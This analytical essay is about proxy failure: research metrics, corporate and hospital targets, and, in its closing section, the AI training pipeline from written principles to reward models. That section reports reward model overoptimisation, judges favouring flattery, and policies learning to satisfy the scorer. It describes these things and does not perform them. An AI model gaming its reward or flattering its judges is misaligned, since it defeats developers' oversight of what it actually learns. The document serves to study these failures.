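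In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) applies the argument to markets. Dopamine evolved where rewards were scarce, but companies can now make "super-addictive goods" that exploit it. In standard economics, the resulting sales may count as evidence that consumers are better off. Sacco thinks this confuses pleasure, or what people choose, with the biological goal of staying alive and healthy, and wants economists to model people as balancing several needs.

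The biology doesn't determine what a market should provide. People knowingly give up some health for food, sport or parenthood, so a policy that treated survival as their only goal would create another proxy failure. Sacco's recommendation to account for several needs is more plausible, but John and colleagues note that it includes little detail on how to limit the harm from addictive products. One option, based on Ainslie's test, is to let gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry, as many countries do. Gamblers can then act on the preference they hold when they are away from the tables.

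## Research evaluation: one metric replaced by the next

Universities and funders want true and relevant research, but they can't wait years to learn which findings hold up, and few committees read everything each applicant has written. They therefore use proxies, which they have replaced or supplemented several times over the past half century. Scientists respond to these metrics much as they respond to other rewards. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) cites evidence that a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles, produces a fast and reliable reward signal in neuroscientists' brains. Publication records go back decades, so the effects of proxies are easier to trace in research than in most social systems.

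### Publication counts

Counting papers makes evaluators less dependent on reputation and personal connections, but it also gives researchers a reason to split one study into several thin papers or add each other's names as authors. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count" and describes a surge of papers just good enough for a conference to accept, written by students and young professors in theoretical computer science.

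Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, reasoned that if Goodhart's law has much influence on academia, researchers and journals should visibly over-optimise their own measures. Across more than 120 million papers, they found trends towards longer author lists, shorter papers, more self-citation and longer reference lists. These trends inflate paper and citation counts, but we can't infer anyone's motives from them. A long author list may include people who didn't contribute, or the experiment may have needed more people.

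Australia provides a more direct test because its government tied some university funding to publication counts in the 1990s. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that output had risen most in journals with little citation impact. But Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and found that the impact of Australian research had improved.

### Careless methods can spread without cheating

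In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled how rewarding output could damage science even if no researcher responded to the reward. Laboratories in the model differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot, with small random changes. The false positive rate is

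α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

W is the chance of detecting a real effect, and e is effort. The table sets W at 0.8 and assumes that one in ten tested hypotheses is true.

| Effort | Studies per period | False positive rate | Positive findings per period | Share of positive findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

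In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 10 gets more than three times as many positive findings, which are the easiest to publish. Its methods therefore spread, and even more careless methods later replace them. This can happen even if everyone sincerely uses the methods they learned as students. Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it.

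The result depends on researchers always having some way to publish more by being less rigorous. A journal that required large samples could remove part of that advantage. The 2016 model also leaves out researchers' desire to be right. In Braganza's model, which includes this motive, it can keep practices from becoming entirely proxy-oriented, although competition still makes it harder for people to pursue their shared goal. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of surveys of the behavioural sciences and found no improvement in studies' ability to detect real effects, despite decades of complaints from methodologists. Their model explains this well, but inertia would also explain it.

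### The journal impact factor

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor in the 1960s to help choose journals for a citation index. Evaluators later used it to judge the papers in those journals and the people who wrote them, because a paper in a much-cited journal had presumably passed a harder test than one that only added to a publication count.

impact factor = this year's citations to the journal's previous two years ÷ articles it published in those two years

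If the 200 articles a journal published in the previous two years receive 600 citations this year, its impact factor is 3. If the editor persuades 100 authors to add two citations each to those articles, the impact factor rises to 4, though the articles are no better. In a survey Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong published in 2012, about one in five researchers said editors had pressed them to add citations to the journal without identifying anything missing from their paper.

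Authors have reasons to go along with this. In a commentary on the 2024 article by John and colleagues, Watve cites a report that researchers who agree to manipulate citations are more likely to get their papers published. Watve calls the arrangement *proxy complementarity*, meaning that several parties benefit from the same proxy in different ways and so reinforce each other's dependence on it. Many of the people best placed to stop the inflation gain from it. The journal gets a higher impact factor, the author gets a more impressive CV, reviewers can ask for citations to their own work, and universities and funders avoid the work of reading papers.

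Journals that cite themselves too often are easy to spot, and Thomson Reuters, the company that published impact factors, suspended some of them from its rankings. Some editors then arranged for their journals to cite one another. In 2013 Thomson Reuters suspended several Brazilian journals for this practice, which it called citation stacking. One of the editors blamed Brazil's evaluation system for relying so heavily on impact factors.

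### The h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to rate individual researchers. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but they do not have 21 papers with at least 21 each. The index corrects a weakness of paper counts, which uncited papers can inflate, and one of citation totals, which a single highly cited paper can inflate. Researchers can still raise it by citing their own papers that are just short of the threshold. Fabricated papers can also raise it. In 2010 Cyril Labbé posted computer-generated papers that cited one another, and Google Scholar gave their imaginary author, Ike Antkare, an h-index of 94.

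*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tested how well the h-index matched scientific awards among 4,000 researchers, the 1,000 most cited in each of four fields. The paper used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In one physics dataset, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The table gives averages across all fields and includes h-frac, a version of the index that first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors.

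| Comparison | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|
| Awards so far, 1989 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Awards so far, 2019 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Awards five years later, from 2004 scores | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Awards five years later, from 2014 scores | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Coauthorship seems to explain much of the decline. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and each coauthor received full credit for every citation. The decline remained when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so very large collaborations alone do not explain it.

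This is good evidence that the h-index became less informative, but weaker evidence that efforts to raise it were the cause. Particle physicists work in huge teams because they need huge detectors. If they would have done so regardless of the h-index, much of the failure is open rather than closed. Awards are also only a proxy for good research, and the most cited scientists are an unusual group.

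The good record of h-frac also comes from a period when few researchers had reason to try to raise their own scores. Koltun and Hafner argue from their data that dividing credit is compatible with collaboration. But if jobs depended on h-frac, senior authors would gain by leaving junior colleagues off papers.

### Altmetrics

Citations take years to accumulate and mostly reflect the interest of other academics. Around 2010, researchers proposed also counting downloads, news stories and social media posts, and called these measures altmetrics. Altmetrics accumulate quickly, but automated accounts and paid promotion can easily inflate them. In 2017, Nicolas Robinson-Garcia and colleagues examined tweets about dentistry papers and found that most were mechanical, many of them duplicates or posted by bots.

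It is less clear whether anyone games altmetrics on a large scale, partly because few careers depend on them. In another commentary on the 2024 article, Kapeller and colleagues argue that altmetrics may simply fail to capture research's benefit to society. John and colleagues classify this as an open failure. For example, a false claim about vaccines can attract a lot of attention even if nobody is trying to raise a score.

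### Reforms that reject single metrics

In 2012 a group of editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Its signatories agree not to judge individual papers or researchers by journal impact factors. One of the declaration's stated objections is that editors can manipulate impact factors. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, commit to evaluating research mainly by expert judgement, with numbers in a supporting role.

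Many European institutions put this into practice by reading only a few papers. The German and Dutch funding agencies and Britain's national evaluation of universities limit the number, while the European Research Council allows up to ten. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees that ask each applicant for three papers. In theory, an applicant gains nothing from a fourth, but Huiberts has repeatedly met committee members who still counted papers until somebody reminded them that their institution had signed DORA. The limit also makes each chosen paper matter more, and a candidate can choose one for which a coauthor did most of the work.

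China's reform had to counter larger incentives. In 2016 its universities paid an average of about $44,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*. Scientists and hospital doctors who needed publications for promotion could buy them from *paper mills*, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on author lists. In February 2020 the government told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to assess a few representative works, at least a third of them from Chinese journals. That quota created a new proxy, since a journal's nationality is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

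Paper mills continued to grow. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, over 8,000 of them from the publisher Hindawi, many by authors in China. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of papers suspected of coming from mills was doubling every year and a half, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers in general. Demand for papers clearly persisted, but these figures don't show that China's rules failed, because mills sell to authors in many countries and nobody knows how many papers they would have sold without the rules.

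Expert judgement is an improvement only if experts can tell good research from research that only looks good. Watve doubts that they can, and calls a measure that replaces its goal a *predatory proxy*. Business owners can check whether their indicators lead to profit, but academic institutions have no comparable way to check scientific progress, so they may mistake publications and grants for progress itself. John and colleagues liken this to Merton's goal displacement.

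Watve's main example is type 2 diabetes. In Watve's view, the huge research literature on the disease has not prevented or cured it or reduced deaths. The claim about deaths goes too far, because in a large trial published in 2015, the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths among diabetic patients at high risk of heart disease. The example suggests that some goals in medicine are measurable, and that predatory proxies are a bigger danger in fields where nobody can count deaths or cures.

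### STOC and cheap papers

AI has recently weakened an older proxy, the paper itself. Proving an important theorem used to be good evidence that the authors understood it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people make progress on major open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. This resembles Spence's job market after a signal has become easy for everyone to acquire. Requiring harder theorems may not help if weak authors can produce those too.

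STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had already risen by 50 and 66 per cent, and those to the machine learning conference ICLR had gone from 20,000 to 60,000. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027 if they took action, but the list STOC published in November 2026 contained 1,665.

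STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions. Authors must give their names, post their papers publicly and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk themselves. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

Submissions doubled despite the cap, which still lets someone who used to submit one paper submit five, and lets newcomers join in. The list predates the video deadline, so it doesn't show how many authors dropped out when they had to explain their work. Fortnow expects the video to deter people who generate papers from a few prompts, but warns in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that it could disadvantage non-native English speakers. The rules also end the anonymous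 submission that STOC introduced in 2023, so reviewers can again favour famous names.

Hiring committees face the same problem. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Fortnow recommends the guidelines but predicts that once committees judge authors by their disclosures about AI, authors will word those disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges institutions to announce what they will reward without waiting for others to do so first. FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is surveying researchers about how it should change (Braverman 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, introduction).

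In empirical fields, somebody has to check findings against new data, even when the author understands them. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* (2026) predicts that AI will produce plausible papers faster than researchers can replicate them. In political science, statistically significant published estimates are already about three times as large as replication estimates.

### Treadmill or ordinary improvement?

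In a proxy treadmill, evaluators replace a measure because people have exploited it, and the new measure deteriorates in turn. If evaluators were simply improving their measures, each new one should track quality better than the last and keep doing so once careers depended on it.

The sequence from paper counts to altmetrics looks more like attempted improvement than a treadmill. Garfield needed to select journals, Hirsch wanted a fair summary of a career, and altmetrics advocates wanted faster and broader evidence. None of them was mainly responding to cheating. The clearest treadmill is in the gaming of the impact factor, where editors moved from self-citation to citation stacking and Thomson Reuters responded to both. DORA and China's rules were also partly responses to gaming. The old proxies stayed in use. Applicants to Huiberts's committees still attach a full list of publications,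 just as the females in McCoy and Haig's example still prefer red males after they start judging the dance.

It is harder to show that gaming made the measures less informative. The growth of research teams may explain Koltun and Hafner's results better than gaming does. George Lozano and colleagues found in 2012 that impact factors had become worse at predicting the citations of individual papers since about 1990, but they attributed this to the internet, which lets readers find papers without following particular journals.

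STOC may provide a cleaner test, because its organisers stated the problem in advance and describe the rules as experiments. It would be another round of the treadmill if authors started reading AI-written scripts on camera, reviewers found that good videos no longer indicated understanding, and the organisers switched to live questioning. The video will have been an improvement if authors with accepted papers can answer questions about their work in June 2027, and the same kind of video still identifies authors who can do so several years later.

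## Proxy chains in organisations and the proxy cascade

When Australia's government tied some university funding to publication counts, its proxy for good research, publishing more became a goal of the universities, which then needed ways to get their staff to publish. This is a *proxy chain*, a series of levels in which each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Most large organisations work this way, as do some methods of training AI models.

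The proxy cascade, by contrast, is the claim by John and colleagues that selection at the top, such as competition between firms, limits proxy failure at lower levels. It is easy to confuse with a proxy chain, partly because managers use the word "cascading" for passing targets down. A chain does not limit failure on its own, and each extra link is another place where a measure can diverge from a goal.

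### A firm and its salespeople

In John and colleagues' example, a company must make a profit to survive. Its management judges the sales department by revenue, and the department judges its salespeople by the number of telephone calls they make.

| Regulator | Goal | Proxy | How the proxy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Products that people find useful | Profit | Firms profit from harm to others |
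| Management | Profit | Sales revenue | The department inflates revenue |
| Sales department | Sales revenue | Number of calls | Salespeople cut calls short |

Suppose the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, such as recording next year's sales early. If this damages profit enough, the firm goes bankrupt. The risk of bankruptcy therefore gives managers a reason to check the department's figures.

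Now suppose the salespeople hurry. Someone who makes 60 short calls a day and sells to 2 per cent of customers averages 1.2 sales, while someone who makes 20 longer calls and sells to 10 per cent averages 2. The first makes more calls but brings in less revenue, so the department's managers have a reason to change the measure. If they don't, the firm's profit suffers, and bankruptcy is again possible. Market pressure can therefore reach salespeople even though nobody outside the firm knows how many calls they make.

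### How organisations pass targets down

Peter Drucker popularised *management by objectives* in 1954. Managers and subordinates agree on objectives that serve the organisation's overall objectives, then review progress against them. Many organisations track progress with *key performance indicators* (KPIs), such as revenue per branch or complaints per month.

Andy Grove developed a related system, *objectives and key results* (OKRs), at Intel in the 1970s, and the investor John Doerr brought it to Google in 1999. Each OKR pairs a goal in words with a few measurable results. In Doerr's example of an American football team, the general manager's objective is to make money for the owner, and one key result is winning the Super Bowl. That result becomes the head coach's objective, with key results such as passing yards per game. Doerr warns against deriving every goal from the level above, and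 recommends keeping OKRs largely separate from pay.

With targets like these, employees know what to do even when they can't see how their work affects profit. The targets also make rewards more immediate and personal than a small share in the firm's success. But they can go wrong at any level. John and colleagues describe how Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid typists for each keystroke, which apparently led them to tap the same key repeatedly during lunch. At a large bank, incentives for customer satisfaction soon rewarded some of the least profitable branches.

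### Baker's angle

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker (1992) showed that paying people for something other than the employer's real objective generally prevents the best possible result, even if employees don't mind risk. In 2002 Baker described the mismatch between the measure and the objective as an angle, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) do the same in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*.

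Imagine that a salesperson can put effort into dialling or into persuading. An arrow *f* shows how much each kind of effort adds to profit, and an arrow *g* shows how much each adds to the measure. The angle between them is θ. If the salesperson earns a bonus *b* for each point on the measure, and effort costs them half the square of its amount, they will choose an amount of effort *b*|*g*| in the direction of *g* (the bars mean the length of an arrow). The surplus, which is the added profit minus the cost of effort, is then

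surplus = b|f||g| cos θ − ½b²|g|²

The best bonus is b = |f| cos θ ÷ |g|, which gives a surplus of ½|f|² cos² θ. If the firm could pay for profit directly, the surplus would be ½|f|², so the best bonus on the flawed measure yields a fraction cos² θ of that.

If dialling and persuading contribute equally to profit but only dialling raises the call count, θ is 45° and the share is one half. The firm gets the right amount of dialling and no persuading. The table also shows what happens if the firm ignores the mismatch and sets the bonus high enough to produce as much effort as a perfect measure would.

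| Angle between goal and measure | Share of surplus with the best bonus | Share if the firm ignores the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 7% | −48% |

In a proxy chain, the angles can add up or cancel. Suppose revenue is 30° away from profit, and the call count is 30° away from revenue. If both measures neglect the same thing, such as whether customers will be worth keeping, the call count may be 60° from profit, and the best bonus secures only 25 per cent of the surplus. If the errors are opposite, the call count is 0° from profit and the firm can secure 100 per cent. This might happen if revenue gave too much weight to large, unprofitable customers and the call count gave too much weight to small ones. If the errors are unrelated (at right angles to each other), the call count is about 41° from profit and the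 share is 56 per cent. The number of links doesn't determine how badly a chain fails.

These shares assume that whoever sets the bonus wants to maximise profit. A department that wants to maximise revenue sees an error of only 30° and sets too large a bonus. If effort can raise revenue as readily as profit, the firm then keeps only about 12 per cent of the surplus, instead of 25 per cent, in the 60° case.

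### Why weak incentives can be best

As the angle grows, the best bonus shrinks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) reaches a stronger conclusion, that a fixed wage can be best even when there are good measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. The paper sets out to explain why so many employment contracts specify fixed wages.

Their explanation is that tasks compete for an employee's attention. Suppose a salesperson on a fixed wage willingly works eight hours a day and divides them as the firm asks, four on calls and four on helping existing customers. The firm can count the calls but can't measure the help. Even a small bonus for calls gives the salesperson a reason to spend all eight hours on them. If customers leave when nobody helps them, the firm does better without the bonus. This argument depends on people doing some useful work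 without a bonus. If the salesperson would otherwise do nothing, a bonus for calls may be better than a fixed wage.

Employees still have incentives to look good without a bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may still teach to the test if good scores improve their prospects of a raise. They also show that a distorted measure can help by partly offsetting the distortion in another signal. If employees already neglect quantity because promotion depends on a misleading impression of quality, a bonus for quantity alone may work better than one for a balanced measure.

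### The argument for a cascade

None of this requires a market, and a badly designed bonus could in principle last forever. John and colleagues' argument that it won't has three premises:

1. Something at the top removes or reforms organisations that do badly on the top-level proxy.
2. Proxy failure at lower levels makes organisations do worse on that proxy.
3. Either people inside the organisation find and correct the failure, or organisations with better measures replace it.

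If all three hold, proxy failure at any level creates pressure to reduce it. John and colleagues expect the result to be noisy, with treadmills at some levels and more reliable proxies at others. They also expect proxy failure to matter more where there is no market. Their example, which they call apocryphal, is a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when its target was quantity, then one gigantic nail when the target was weight.

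Some evidence supports the argument. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen reported that badly managed manufacturing firms were more common where competition was weak. They judged management partly by how firms set targets and monitored performance, but they did not measure gaming directly.

### Losses too small for the market to notice

A failure can be serious for the people involved but have little effect on profit. Suppose gaming halves the output of a team that produces 2 per cent of a firm's profit, so that profit falls by 1 per cent. If profit also varies by about 10 per cent a year for other reasons, distinguishing the loss from chance would take about 400 years of accounts (using the common threshold of two standard errors). Bankruptcy is therefore a poor way to correct small failures, and managers must do most of the correcting. This is one source of the slack that lets poor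 proxies persist.

The American bank Wells Fargo is a real case similar to the firm with the call counts. Its managers treated the number of products each household used as a sign of strong customer relationships, aimed for eight per household and gave branch employees demanding sales targets. To meet them, employees opened accounts without customers' knowledge. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million. The bank had fired about 5,300 employees over five years, and its own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. A broader review in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into conduct that went back to 2002.

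The market did little to stop this. The bank initially refunded about $2.6 million in fees, while its annual profit was over $20 billion. It also reported products per household to investors as evidence of success, so the measure was useful to senior managers even when it was wrong. Managers knew about the cheating, since they fired thousands of people for it, but they kept the sales targets until the scandal. Most of the pressure to abandon the targets came from journalists, prosecutors and regulators.

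Wells Fargo did eventually suffer serious consequences, so one could say that the cascade worked slowly. John and colleagues note that we may see proxy failure inside firms because markets haven't yet had time to respond to a new form of gaming. But if any delay is acceptable, almost no observation could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to predict how quickly failures of a given size should disappear, or compare similar firms under stronger and weaker competition.

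According to John and colleagues, economists have sometimes made the opposite mistake by treating the existence of a business practice as evidence that it is optimal. By that reasoning, a very profitable bank's use of sales targets for more than a decade would have been evidence that the targets were optimal.

### Hospital waiting times in England

English hospitals faced strong pressure from above, although they did not operate in an ordinary market. From 2001, the government rated each public health care organisation, known as a trust, on about 50 kinds of target. It published the ratings, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror".

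Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. By the end of March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Wales is an especially useful comparison because it and England had similar policies, hospital structures and resources before 2001, and differed afterwards mainly in the consequences for hospitals that failed (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009, *Naming & Shaming*).

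Bevan and Hood also document gaming. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident they could see them within four hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

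Patient surveys give an independent check on the emergency figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported seeing 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. If the surveys are comparable, emergency care did become faster, but by less than the official figures suggest.

Later assessments also found benefits and drawbacks. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, had no doubt in 2013 that the system had reduced waits. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes research by the economist Graham Cookson, who found that the targets shortened waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to return to hospital.

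The hospital figures support the idea that pressure at the top can change behaviour several levels down. But the pressure was to report short waits, and nobody systematically audited the reports. Bevan and Hood suggest a suspicious observer might think the lack of auditing was deliberate, because evidence of gaming would have undermined the government's reported success. Soviet supervisors tolerated or even encouraged gaming when their own success depended on the same indicators as the factories' success. A cascade therefore requires somebody near the top to lose when the figures are false. A firm loses because it can't pay its bills with inflated revenue, but a minister may benefit from inflated performance figures until voters notice.

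### When profit is the wrong target

Even a cascade that works perfectly only aligns the lower levels with the proxy at the top. Profit is itself a flawed proxy for people's welfare. John and colleagues' main example is pollution, which can harm people who neither buy nor sell the product. If a factory can save money by polluting a river, stronger competition gives its managers more reason to find and exploit that saving.

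Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) found this kind of effect among private garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers want a pass and can go elsewhere next time, so leniency brings in business. Competition led the garages to do more of what their customers wanted, which worked against the tests' purpose of cleaner air.

Failure inside a firm can even benefit everyone else. If a tobacco company's salespeople spend their time on useless calls, the company earns less and people may smoke less. In Baker's terms, an error lower in the chain has partly cancelled the error at the top.

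John and colleagues accept that markets don't automatically serve society's goals. They reply that people make the rules of market selection and can change them, for example by taxing carbon emissions so that polluters bear more of the cost. This seems right, but it means the cascade can't replace political judgement about what the top-level proxy should be, and a more effective cascade does more harm where the rules are bad.

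### What selection can and cannot do

John and colleagues also apply the cascade to biology, with natural selection at its top level. Females may prefer males with ever larger ornaments, but if an ornament becomes too cumbersome, the males that carry it die. John and colleagues describe these biological examples as initial ideas that need much more research.

Natural selection also leaves room for a lot of inefficiency. Newborn opossums must crawl to their mother's pouch and attach to a teat. In 1920 the zoologist Carl Hartman reported 18 newborns reaching a pouch with only 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed in this race as the mother's proxy for quality, and think it favours newborns that put too much of their growth into their forearms. If every newborn had forearms half the size, the same ones would win and all would save energy, but a newborn that had smaller forearms than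 its rivals would be at a disadvantage. The species survives anyway. John and colleagues suggest that the need for strong forearms at birth may be why no marsupial has evolved into anything like a whale or a bat, a limitation that would have taken millions of years to appear.

In a commentary, Jonathan Bartlett objects that John and colleagues give selection too much credit. He argues that selection can eliminate bad proxies or favour good ones that already exist, but can't create or repair a proxy. If every firm in an industry uses the number of calls as its proxy, bankruptcies won't lead to a better measure until somebody thinks of one. He adds that a manager can choose a measure for what it may achieve later, whereas natural selection can't favour a trait for its future usefulness.

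John and colleagues reply that Bartlett's point doesn't conflict with theirs. A peacock with too large a tail will die and a firm that is unprofitable for too long will go bankrupt, regardless of how tails or performance indicators arose. They call this a "hard constraint" on proxy failure.

The reply defends a weaker claim than the original article made. A hard constraint rules out failures bad enough to destroy the organisation or organism. The article also says that the cascade explains why markets and natural selection coordinate complex systems so efficiently. Such coordination requires a supply of better proxies as well as the removal of bad ones. In biology, mutation and inheritance can supply better proxies, because small improvements accumulate over generations. In a firm, the supply depends on managers who look for better measures and can benefit from using them. Wells Fargo's managers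 had enough information to change the sales targets, but for years they fired employees instead.

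## From written principles to trained model: the proxy chain in AI feedback

AI companies use a proxy chain to turn the values they intend into a chatbot's behaviour. They write the values down, and human or AI judges rate a model's answers against them. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the companies use its scores to train the chatbot.

### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it helpful or honest. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then with *reinforcement learning*. In this last stage, the model answers many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

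People can't score every answer in a long training run, so developers collect a smaller number of comparisons. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices train a *reward model* to predict what a judge would prefer. In the standard version it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

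Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent. Training then changes the chatbot, called the policy, in whatever way raises its scores.

| Link | Goal | Proxy | Failure that researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values to principles | What the developers intend | A written document | Reasonable readings of the same text lead to different behaviour |
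| Principles to judgements | Answers that follow the document | Ratings by people or AI models | Judges sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy |
| Judgements to reward model | The ratings a judge would give | The reward model's score | The score keeps rising after quality starts to fall |
| Reward model to policy | Good behaviour in use | High-scoring behaviour in training | The policy learns to follow whatever does the scoring |

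Real pipelines are less tidy. In mathematics and programming, for instance, automatic tests often replace both the judge and the reward model.

### Constitutional AI

The version of AI feedback that uses written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI*, published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and admitted they had chosen them in a fairly ad hoc way.

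The method has two phases, as TDWI (2026) explains. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training examples. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits the principles. Those choices train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues still used human judgements of helpfulness.

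They also reported a proxy failure in which some models, after training for too long, became overly harsh or added the same reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A judge who prefers a kind answer in one comparison may not want that phrase in every conversation.

### Today's written principles

Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, both of which can help train later models. If Claude misreads a passage, the same mistake could enter both the conversations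 and the rankings.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024. It is written mainly for people, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and describes the behaviour the company wants without specifying how to produce it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style.

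Anthropic made a similar move from rules towards reasons. In a press statement quoted by Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said that models have to understand why the company wants certain behaviour if they are to handle unfamiliar situations. Broad values are less likely than detailed rules to require something their authors never wanted. But they leave more for the judge to interpret, so some of the error may move to the next link in the chain.

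OpenAI has some evidence about that link. When it uses an AI grader to check answers against the Spec, it also gives the grader a short rubric for each prompt, which a person writes or checks. OpenAI found that the rubrics made the evaluation more accurate, even though the Spec should in theory be enough. Outside researchers have checked the whole chain by comparing models with their developers' published principles, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps.

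OpenAI gives four reasons for such gaps in its own models. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation. A model may produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in other situations.

### Loss without exploitation

A chain can lose a lot of information even if every link is good and nothing exploits it. Imagine scoring every possible answer to a prompt in five ways: by how well it serves the intended values, how well it follows the written principles, how a judge would rate it, what the reward model would give it, and how strongly the trained policy favours it. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. The correlation between the first and the last is then

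0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Suppose we pick the top 1 per cent of answers by the last score. If the scores follow a bell curve, these answers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on that score. On the intended values, they average only 0.66 × 2.67, or about 1.75, so about a third of the possible gain is lost.

This calculation assumes that the relationships are linear, that the scores jointly follow bell curves, and that each score depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. In Baker's picture of distorted incentives, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°. If the errors in all four links ran in the same direction, such as by overweighting a confident tone, the angles would add up to about 103° and the final correlation would be −0.23. Selecting answers by the last score would then make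 them worse.

With independent errors, stronger selection still improves answers on the intended values, although the gap between those values and the last score widens. The top 0.1 per cent of answers average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the last score and 2.21 on the intended values. The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, since measuring the first link would require some independent record of what the developers intend.

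### Overoptimisation curves

Optimising too hard against a reward model can make answers worse, a more serious failure than this steady loss. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. Having people rate all the answers would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a decline called *overoptimisation*.

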